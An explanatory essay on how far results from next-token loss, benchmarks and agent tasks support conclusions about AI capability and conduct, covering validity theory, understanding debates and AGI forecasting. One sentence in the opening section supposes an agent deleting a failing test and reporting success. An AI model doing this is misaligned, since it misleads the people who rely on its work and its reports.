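# Whether lower-level benchmark results license conclusions about broad AI behaviour

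## What is measured at each level, and what it takes to reason from one to another

Language models are computer programs that learn from large bodies of text how to continue a piece of text. Companies adapt them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The lowest-level tests measure how well a model predicts the next word of a document. Higher-level tests record exam scores, or whether the model finishes a job that would take a person a day, and a few studies record what happens when models are used in workplaces. The low-level tests are cheap to run, but people most want to know whether a system will do useful work and how it will behave when nobody is checking. Developers, regulators and forecasters therefore use low-level results to draw conclusions about higher levels. Psychologists and examiners have argued for decades about the same kind of step, from an exam score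 to a conclusion about the person who sat the exam, and much of what they developed, both concepts and methods, also applies to language models.

### Five levels of measurement

The lowest level is token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. After the words "The capital of France is", a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a good model puts most of that probability on "Paris". The evaluator runs the model over text from outside its training data and computes the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next:

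$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave that token based on everything before it. A token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with probability one in a hundred adds 4.61. The loss is measured in nats, named for the natural logarithm, and lower is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

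The next level is short test questions, usually grouped into a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, as its worked example. The model writes a short answer, and the scorer counts it as right if it exactly matches the answer key.

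Agent tasks are longer. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools and sees the results of its actions. In a typical task, the agent receives a software project with a known fault. It opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. The scorer then checks whether the fault is gone.

In real work, a user sets the task and somebody relies on the result. A lawyer asks a research product for a memo on whether a termination clause is enforceable, checks the draft and sends it to the client. The quantity of interest is how often the memo the client receives still contains an error.

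All of this concerns capability, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. The top level, conduct in use, concerns what a system tends to do when it has several options. An agent that cannot get its program to pass a test may report the failure, or it may delete the test and report success. It is capable of both, and only a record of many such occasions shows how often it does each.

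Moving up a level changes more than the difficulty of the task. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes any evaluation by five entries: the object under test, the rule that picks the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. All five differ between an exam for a base model and a memo from a law firm. At the firm, for example, the object under test is a model together with a database, a set of instructions, a citation checker and a lawyer. Both evaluations can be called "legal tasks", but that is no reason to expect the same result.

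### From a score to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a widely used scheme for checking such moves. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as a property of the conclusions that people draw from a score and the uses they make of it, so that no test is valid or invalid by itself. The analyst writes out the steps from the score to the conclusion, states what each step assumes, and looks for evidence on each assumption. The result is a validity argument. Kane typically names four steps, although *The interpretation-use argument* quotes his remark that he meant them "as examples and not as a checklist". Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain them to medical educators in plain words:

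- **Scoring** assumes that the recorded score captures the performance.
- **Generalisation** assumes that the score on these items reflects performance across the whole domain of the test.
- **Extrapolation** assumes that performance in the test reflects performance in real life.
- **Decision** assumes that this performance is a rational basis for the action that somebody proposes to take.

Suppose a model correctly answers 180 of 200 law exam questions, and a firm wonders whether to let it draft client memos.

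For the scoring step, the firm needs to know that the answer key is right, that the marking software reads the model's answers correctly, and that the questions were not in the model's training data. Old exam questions circulate on the web, and a model trained on them can score above its real ability, a problem evaluators call contamination.

The generalisation step is the one with familiar statistics. The 200 questions are a sample of all the questions that the examiners could have set by the same method. With a success rate $p = 0.9$ and $n = 200$ questions, the standard error is

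$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, from 86% to 94%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that justify this calculation: the questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Twenty questions about a single long passage are not 20 independent draws, and an interval that ignores the fact will usually be too narrow. The word itself can mislead. In machine learning "generalisation" mainly names a property of models. In a validity argument, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, it concerns whether a result would recur under other experimental settings.

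The 4-point margin does not apply to memos. An exam of this kind supplies the legal materials with each question, whereas a memo writer has to find the current law, tell a controlling authority from a merely similar one, and cite it. An exam with 20,000 questions would shrink the margin to less than half a point either way, but the firm would know no more about memos. Reynolds connects the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, in which any set of observations fits several rules that disagree about unobserved cases. The 180 correct answers fit "good at legal reasoning", but they fit "good at legal questions that come with their materials" just as well, and also "good at recognising patterns in familiar exam questions". More questions of the same type may never show which description is right, but observations of another type can, such as results on a sample of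 the firm's own requests. Until somebody collects them, the extrapolation from exam questions to memos has no error bar, and a report that prints "90% ± 4" beside a claim about professional work is applying the margin for exam questions to that extrapolation.

Even when an extrapolation is sound, the decision also depends on the consequences of acting on it. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often does not improve the outcome. The law firm likewise has to weigh the harm a defective memo could do against the benefit of a quick one.

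Reynolds quotes Kane's rule that strong evidence for one step does not make up for weakness in another, and adds that even sound steps may not connect. In the worked example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly, and reviewing lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in drafts from a product with its own search function. The product also omits a controlling case on 20% of requests. Neither study looked for omissions, so multiplying the two figures does not reveal that a fifth of the final memos are defective, even though both results are true.

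A chain can break even when its links do meet. Let $B$ be a benchmark score, $D$ the state of the draft (defective or not) and $Z$ the state of the memo after review. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d, B)\,P(D = d \mid B)$$

An evaluator who has studied review separately will usually have only $P(Z \mid D)$, the effect of review averaged over all systems. It can safely replace $P(Z \mid D, B)$ if the benchmark score carries no further information about review once the state of the draft is known. Otherwise the substitution can reverse the ranking of two products, as an example with invented numbers shows. The product with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts in 100, and the other produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%, so the chain predicts 1 defective memo for the higher-scoring product and 4 for the lower-scoring one. But suppose the higher-scoring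 product mostly omits authorities, which leaves no trace in the draft, and the other invents citations, which any reviewer can look up. Reviewers might then catch 5 of the 10 and all of the 40, leaving 5 defective memos from the higher-scoring product and none from the other.

### Better, good enough, or unable

How well a score supports a conclusion also depends on the type of conclusion. The least demanding conclusion is that one model is better than another on the same questions. This comparison depends on the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Suppose a second model answers 172 of the same 200 questions correctly. If the first model alone was right on 10 questions and the second alone on 2, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.4 points and is probably real. If those counts were 18 and 10, the totals would be the same, but the margin would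 be 5.2 points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Model rankings also carry over to new tests better than the models' scores do. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, an influential image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures, following the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the rebuilt version, but their ranking stayed the same.

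A scale can rank models reliably without reliably measuring the distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number for each of 782 models from scores on 64 benchmarks, uses those numbers to track the price of a given capability over time, and then checks the scale using Kane's four steps. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Six of these worked differently for models from different years, a pattern consistent with contamination, so the scoring step failed. Removing the six barely changed the order of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 across 496 models, but it changed the spacing. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimated annual fall in price at constant capability went from about 59% to about 32%. The shift was smaller under the study's preregistered treatment of measurement error, and its interval included zero.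 A reader may therefore trust the order of models on such a scale but have little basis for claiming "twice the progress of last year" or that a model has reached some fixed level.

The hardest conclusion to draw from a score is that a model *cannot* do something. Capability is what a system can do when set up well, so one genuine success shows that the capability exists, while a failure shows only that this set-up did not produce it. The prompt may have been unclear, the agent may have lacked a tool or the time to use it, or the scorer may have rejected a correct answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured output format, which can itself be a difficulty. They also describe an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which, over repeated trials, the highest scores came from outputs that the models rarely generated, so the models could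 do the tasks but were unlikely to do them well. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) observe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that if students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score no longer means what it seemed to.

Even many failures by many competitors may not establish a limit. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 invited researchers to use 15 years of survey data to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. They submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score on any outcome was 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that prediction from the data typically available is likely to be poor, but they show why the result does not establish that life outcomes are unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families against 12,942 recorded features, and later interviews with 40 of the families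 revealed influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong social network outside the immediate family. A negative result about an AI model should likewise be limited to that model, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts tested.

The asymmetry has limits. A success counts only if it is genuine, which excludes lucky guesses and memorised answers. The asymmetry also concerns what a model can do, while many decisions depend on how reliably it does it. For the law firm, the 20 wrong answers are direct evidence of how reliable the model is in that set-up. A better prompt might have corrected some of them, but that matters only if the firm will use it. The 200 questions also provide almost no evidence about rare failures, such as an error that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

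### Past models and the next one

Much of the case for reasoning from lower-level results to broader behaviour rests on correlations across the models released so far, where those that do well on one measure also do well on another. Predicting a new model's performance from such a correlation assumes that whatever linked the two measures in those models also links them in the new one.

Two measures can correlate strongly just because both rise over time. In *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated capability has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models, so anything else that has improved year by year will also correlate with capability, whether or not the two are more closely connected. The paper counts its extrapolation step as passed on this type of evidence, but calls that the least informative result in the audit because almost any competent measure would have passed.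 A stricter check compared the capability estimates with models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

The number of models also overstates the amount of evidence. Many of the models are successive versions from the same few developers, with overlapping training data and similar methods. Reynolds remarks that 32 comparisons among related models and shared benchmarks are not 32 independent replications. A more persuasive test is to write down a prediction for a model from a new lineage or a later period before measuring it.

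A change in training can break an old correlation. Educational testers know this as the problem of coaching. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that a test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both the test score and the pupil's intellectual work in school, but is a poor one if coaching improves only the score. Post-training on problems that resemble a benchmark is coaching in this sense, and it may also raise the broader ability. Results from models without such coaching cannot show whether it does, however closely benchmark scores and the broader ability were correlated among those models.

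### Does the test measure what its name promises?

When a benchmark carries a name like "reasoning", the conclusion involves a construct, which is a property that the test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about that property. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea for cases in which no outside measure is fully adequate. They illustrate it with an imaginary test that may or may not measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival explanation that the test measures academic ambition.

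That example contains two of the standard forms of evidence: convergent validity, where scores agree with other measures of the same or a closely related property, and discriminant validity, where they do not agree with measures of something different. A third form is predictive validity, where scores forecast a later outcome. Scores on a reasoning benchmark should agree with scores on independently built reasoning tests but not with those on tests of, say, emotional intelligence, and they should predict how models do on later work that requires reasoning. Evaluators can test statistically whether two benchmarks share a construct, but one form of evidence cannot replace another. A score may predict well for reasons unrelated to the property the benchmark is named for, and two tests may agree because both reward the same irrelevant skill.

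Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark builders attend to any of this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a small language model left 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
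|---|---|
| Defines the property it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes items only from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
| Samples items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

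Of the papers that defined the property they measured, 47.8% gave a contested definition. Most papers in the sample compared models without even the simple calculation behind the "4 points either way", and more than two thirds made no comparison that would help judge whether results extend to realistic use. These figures describe what papers report, and a benchmark whose paper reports little may still predict well. The coding also involved judgement, and on 46 papers that two reviewers read independently, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything after 2024.

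### Two accounts of what a benchmark owes its users

Philosophers have proposed two main accounts of how to do better. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) draws on Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a term like "anxiety" or "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a web of laws that link it to other properties and to things people can observe. They called this web a nomological network.

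For a benchmark, this means that before writing any tests, the designer specifies which narrow tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning should relate to neighbouring abilities such as working memory. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human cognitive abilities. The designer then builds and validates a benchmark for each narrow task, combines them into a reasoning score, and checks across many models whether the score correlates with the neighbouring abilities as the theory predicts. If models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the designer would have to revise either the benchmark or the theory, and revising the theory would change the meaning of "reasoning". Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

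The map describes human abilities, and Freiesleben grants that its transfer to language models is a substantial assumption. The correlations would also come from closely related models, a statistical problem that weakens every argument from past systems.

The argument-based account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt from Kane, instead requires benchmark users to state the exact conclusion, list the conditions under which it follows, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Users need no theory of reasoning if the conclusion is not about reasoning. Freiesleben objects that this leaves the central matter, what the test measures, underdescribed. Reynolds replies that even strong evidence that a model is good at reasoning would not show that the result holds once the model is part of a product, or that lawyers catch the product's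 mistakes. Those claims need their own evidence, whether or not anyone settles what reasoning is.

The two accounts conflict less than this exchange suggests. Kane held that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them, and Freiesleben and Zezulka allow such theories a place within the argument. Whether a network is needed depends on the conclusion. The claim that a model can reason needs one. The claim that a model which passes a certain test will complete a certain kind of job does not, but it needs evidence from the job.

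## What predicting the next token shows about understanding and agency

A base model is trained only to give a high probability to the token that comes next. Some people conclude that such a system cannot understand what it writes or plan ahead, while others argue that nothing could predict text very well without understanding whatever produced it. Both groups draw conclusions about the upper levels directly from the training objective, without using test scores.

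### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued for the sceptical conclusion with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable between them. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

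The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form, meaning strings of characters or words.
2. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
3. Nothing can learn that relation from form alone.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

*Climbing towards NLU* adopts the account of meaning as a definition, so its argument depends on the claim that form alone is not enough. That claim predicts failures like the octopus's only if what people write about the world carries little usable information about it, which is doubtful. Enough distances between towns, copied from road signs, determine the towns' layout except for rotation and mirror reversal, so a system that had read only the signs could work out distances that no sign gives. It still could not point to any of the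 towns, and Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the link to the real towns is what they meant by meaning. But on that reading, their conclusion no longer predicts that the system will fail to answer questions about distances. It does not predict failure with the bear either, because the web, unlike the telegraph cable, contains plenty of advice about bears and sticks.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose, because Bender and Koller apply the term "language model" only to systems trained solely on string prediction. Their premises don't cover a model that has also learned from whether its programs ran, or much of what a product does with its tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected an early OpenAI coding model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models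 without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The gain came largely from the databases and could not be inferred from the model's training objective.

A model emits one token at a time and cannot take any back, but this does not show that it never looks more than one token ahead. The argument that it does confuses choosing one token at a time with considering one token at a time. Chess players also make one move at a time, but they consider later moves when choosing it.

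*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the way models are trained can keep them from learning to plan. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, whether or not it would have produced them itself. Suppose the task is to write out the path from the centre of a star-shaped map to a named endpoint. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out which arm leads to the endpoint. Once it is given that step, it can just follow the arm. Training therefore rewards following the arm on most tokens, which takes no planning, and the model may never learn to choose the first step. The paper attributes this failure to the training method, not the network architecture. It also notes that some multi-step tasks become learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps, so the result identifies tasks on which next-token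 prediction fails to teach planning but does not show how common they are.

### Predicting well enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the opposite argument in a 2023 interview. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who observe, reason and pursue goals write the text on which models train.
2. The best possible predictor gives each continuation the probability that those people and their circumstances give it.
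3. A system can do that only by modelling the people and the world they write about.
4. Therefore a system that predicts text well enough understands what produced it.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, gives the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. The professor thinks in silence and then answers. The transcript doesn't include that thinking, so a system needs some of the physics to predict the answer reliably.

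The argument depends on the words "well enough". Its premises describe the best possible predictor, but its conclusion is about models whose loss is merely low. Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on physics. Suppose one token in 10,000 does, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 where an expert would give 0.9. This raises the loss on that token by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 nats, but raises the average by only 0.00045 nats. A model can therefore come very close to the minimum loss without having learned any physics.

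Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a version of the argument for recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They consider a judge, in the form of a program of limited size, that reads a passage and the next $k$ tokens and returns a yes or a no. The judge might check whether a sum is correct. Let $\alpha$ be the judge's advantage, the difference between how often it answers yes to the model's text and to real text. If $\alpha$ is above zero, a modified model that makes the suspicious continuations less likely has a lower loss, by at least

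$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

nats per token. A model whose loss would hardly fall any further, even with a slightly larger network, therefore leaves no such judge with much of an advantage. Nobody has to know in advance what the judge would look for. That supports Sutskever's idea that prediction training pushes towards whatever structure the text has, including structure that spans many tokens.

The formula also shows that the training pressure may be weak. If the model's sums fail the check 10 percentage points more often than real ones, over windows of 100 tokens, the guaranteed reduction in loss is 0.000025 nats per token. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of the given size, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to do. Its bound on running time also grows at least exponentially with $k$.

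Cao and Vempala also give a case in which prediction is harder than writing. A person can produce the sentence "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that has to continue the sentence must factor the number, and no known method does this efficiently for large enough numbers. Knowing that the writer multiplied two primes would not help. Predicting the next token accurately may therefore demand more than human ability, but the training objective does not guarantee that any model reaches that level.

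The inference from modelling people to agency is weaker still. A system that predicts what ambitious people write has to represent ambition, but it does not need any of its own, just as a historian can follow a general's plans without sharing his aims. Whether it acts as an agent also depends on its post-training and the tools around it. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out, next-token prediction can amount to a policy for choosing actions once a program carries out the model's output and feeds the results back. Sutskever does not treat good prediction as conclusive. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he called the models' ability to generalise inadequate and could not explain why they did so much better on benchmarks than in practice.

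### An objective is not a mechanism

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in the 1982 book *Vision* that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and what steps turn them into the output. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. A cash register and a shopkeeper with a pencil compute the same totals using different steps and different physical machinery.

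"It predicts the next token" is a description at the computational level. The training objective constrains a model's outputs, because training discards versions that predict badly, but it does not specify how the trained model arrives at its predictions. Stored phrases, rules of grammar and a detailed simulation of a physics professor could all contribute. People who say that a model is "just" a next-token predictor, and so cannot be reasoning, are inferring simple steps from a simple goal. Sutskever makes the opposite leap when he infers one particular kind of mechanism from excellent outputs.

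Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person solving an equation is thinking about neither. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, adds that reducing models to next-token prediction leaves out explanations people need. Users want a joke or a piece of advice, and "it predicted the next token" is equally true of a good joke and a bad one. These replies show that the sceptical inference is invalid, but showing that any given model understands anything would require evidence from the algorithmic level.

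The distinction matters for the remaining inferences from lower-level results to broad behaviour, because two mechanisms can have the same loss on ordinary text and behave quite differently on an unfamiliar request. The loss is consistent with either mechanism, just as 180 correct exam answers are consistent with several descriptions of the model that gave them.

### Evidence about the mechanism

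In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. In the main example, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, internal features representing possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". These interventions are causal evidence that the model chose a word to end on and then wrote the line to reach it. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a system that emits one token at a time cannot look ahead. However, the plan covers only one line of verse, and the model had also gone through post-training, so the ability may not come entirely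 from learning to predict the next token.

Even a pure prediction task can involve an elaborate mechanism that nobody could have inferred from the objective. Astral Codex Ten describes another Anthropic study, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line along a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space, and makes comparisons by operations that amount to rotating such curves.

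Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, studied the question by examining what models write in invented languages. Emily Bender and co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and the study tests a strong reading of it, that surface statistics such as which words tend to occur together explain everything a model does. The researchers described languages whose rules run against ordinary text and gave no examples of correct output. One test used pairs of letters that are rare in English. Some prompts asked for an ordinary story, some listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English, and some presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Each model wrote 50 stories per condition. The table gives the median share of letter pairs that came from the rare list.

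| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama (base model, unedited output) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The last two columns are far apart for the three post-trained models. They would look alike if the models merely echoed their prompts, so the difference came from what the instructions meant. On two harder translation tasks, some models matched the answer key exactly. The researchers searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

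This refutes the narrowest account of what models do, but outputs alone cannot show which other account is correct. The result for Llama, the only base model in the group, also complicates conclusions about next-token prediction itself. Its stories in the new language were statistically no different from those it wrote after only seeing the list, though it did better on other rules, such as one that required a second verb in each sentence. The clearest successes came from models with further training, and the study was not designed to separate the effect of that training from the effect of next-token prediction.

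### Where the objective does predict behaviour

Reasoning from the training objective works better when it predicts which cases will be harder. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict internet text should lean towards probable text even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, when the task is common and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely.

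"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. The frequency of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 places is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly from the 13-place cipher but wrongly decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

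The error has the form the theory predicts. A system that is unsure of its decoding can weigh two things, how well each candidate sentence fits the cipher text and how common such a sentence is:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

If the system decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would not matter. When decoding is unreliable, the second factor biases the output towards fluent English, even if that is not the message that was encrypted.

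McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. o1's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had nearly vanished, but it reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters, the common version, and 99.9% when using second letters, the rare version, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one.

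So the direction of the effect could be predicted correctly from the objective, but its size depended on everything else in training. Within about a year, later results showed that GPT-4's 13% was not a limit of next-token predictors. These results are from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the strongest current models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) looked for the same kind of bias in small Gemma and Llama models in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They showed the models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, but each model favoured some over others, and the preferences differed between models.

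### People are worse at predicting tokens

People are worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, which suggests that loss does not measure understanding on a single scale for all systems. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had sixty people read passages from the web and guess each next token, showing them the right answer after every guess. Across 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by the standards of the day, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

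The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because they had not learned how the software splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. A second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidates at a time and stated how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than GPT-2-small, although part of the gap is probably due to people handling numerical probabilities badly.

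In the same period, people wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to spread its probability over all of them, including details of spelling, formatting and proper names that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Broad factual memory also helps with prediction, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* notes that models may predict better than people for that reason and still plan badly.

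When two systems are of different kinds, better next-token prediction therefore does not imply better performance on broader tasks. A model that beats people at next-token prediction may be much worse than they are at writing, and a person's high perplexity is not evidence of poor understanding. Among similar models, loss does track task scores to a degree that researchers have measured. But reaching human-level loss, which small models had already surpassed by 2022, does not show that a model equals people in general.

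### Turning loss into a length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a different threshold, based on how long a model's text can pass for human text rather than on how well people predict text. The research group Epoch AI calls this method the Direct Approach.

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. Call that floor $L_\infty$. The excess, $L - L_\infty$, is the average over human text of

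$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

where $x$ is the next token and both probabilities take account of the text so far. Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities, reads a text of unknown origin one token at a time, and adds up these logarithms. Starting from even odds, the judge has 20-to-1 evidence when the sum reaches ln(20), about 3, in either direction. Each token moves the sum by the excess loss on average, so the number of tokens the judge needs is roughly

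$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{L - L_\infty}$$

With an excess loss of 0.25 nats per token, $n$ is about 12, so the model can be detected within a sentence. At 0.001 nats, $n$ is about 3,000, the length of a long essay. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) derives this relationship, which implies that halving the excess loss doubles the length of text over which a model passes.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge extracts only a fixed fraction of the available evidence from each token and so needs $s$ times as many tokens as an ideal judge. With a slowdown of 10, the two figures become 120 and 30,000 tokens. They then pick a length that matters, such as that of a scientific paper, and find the excess loss at which a model's text would pass as human for that length. They use a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates loss to model size and training data, to estimate the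 computing power needed to reach that loss.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined this with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. Its default settings gave a 57% chance that AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution would be feasible by 2030, with a median date of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI warned that the output was not its considered view. Liu asked only what it would cost, under the same law, to scale up a GPT-style model until its papers passed peer review. Liu's estimate was about 200 years of world economic output, which led Liu to conclude that the first such AI would almost certainly not be a GPT-style model.

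### The assumptions behind the length

Much of that spread comes from inputs that nobody has measured well. Epoch AI took its slowdown factor from a poll of its own staff. The median answer was 53, and the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. With a slowdown of 290, the threshold for a paper of 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the typical length, is an excess loss of 0.16 nats. Liu puts GPT-4's excess at 0.14, so GPT-4 would already meet that threshold. With a slowdown of 10, the threshold is 0.005 nats. Under Liu's version of the scaling law, each halving of the excess takes about 90 times as much computing power, so reaching 0.005 would take more than a billion times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Liu also tried to estimate the slowdown from a large online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a machine. This gave a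 slowdown between 5 and 14, but the estimate depends on guesses about how many tokens the players exchanged and about the loss of the models they chatted with.

The floor is uncertain too. It is a constant in the fitted curve, and other methods give different values. Liu cites a text-compression estimate of 0.7 ± 0.2 bits per character. That margin is about 0.6 nats per token, hundreds of times larger than the excess of 0.001 that would need to be measured.

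The derivation also treats language as a process whose long-run statistics are the same in any sufficiently long sample. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, accepted this as a reasonable approximation but wondered whether it fits texts that report new discoveries. Sempere was more critical of the slowed-down judge, because people sometimes update in the wrong direction as well as too slowly. Sempere also worried about a model that writes almost perfectly but has occasional glaring tells.

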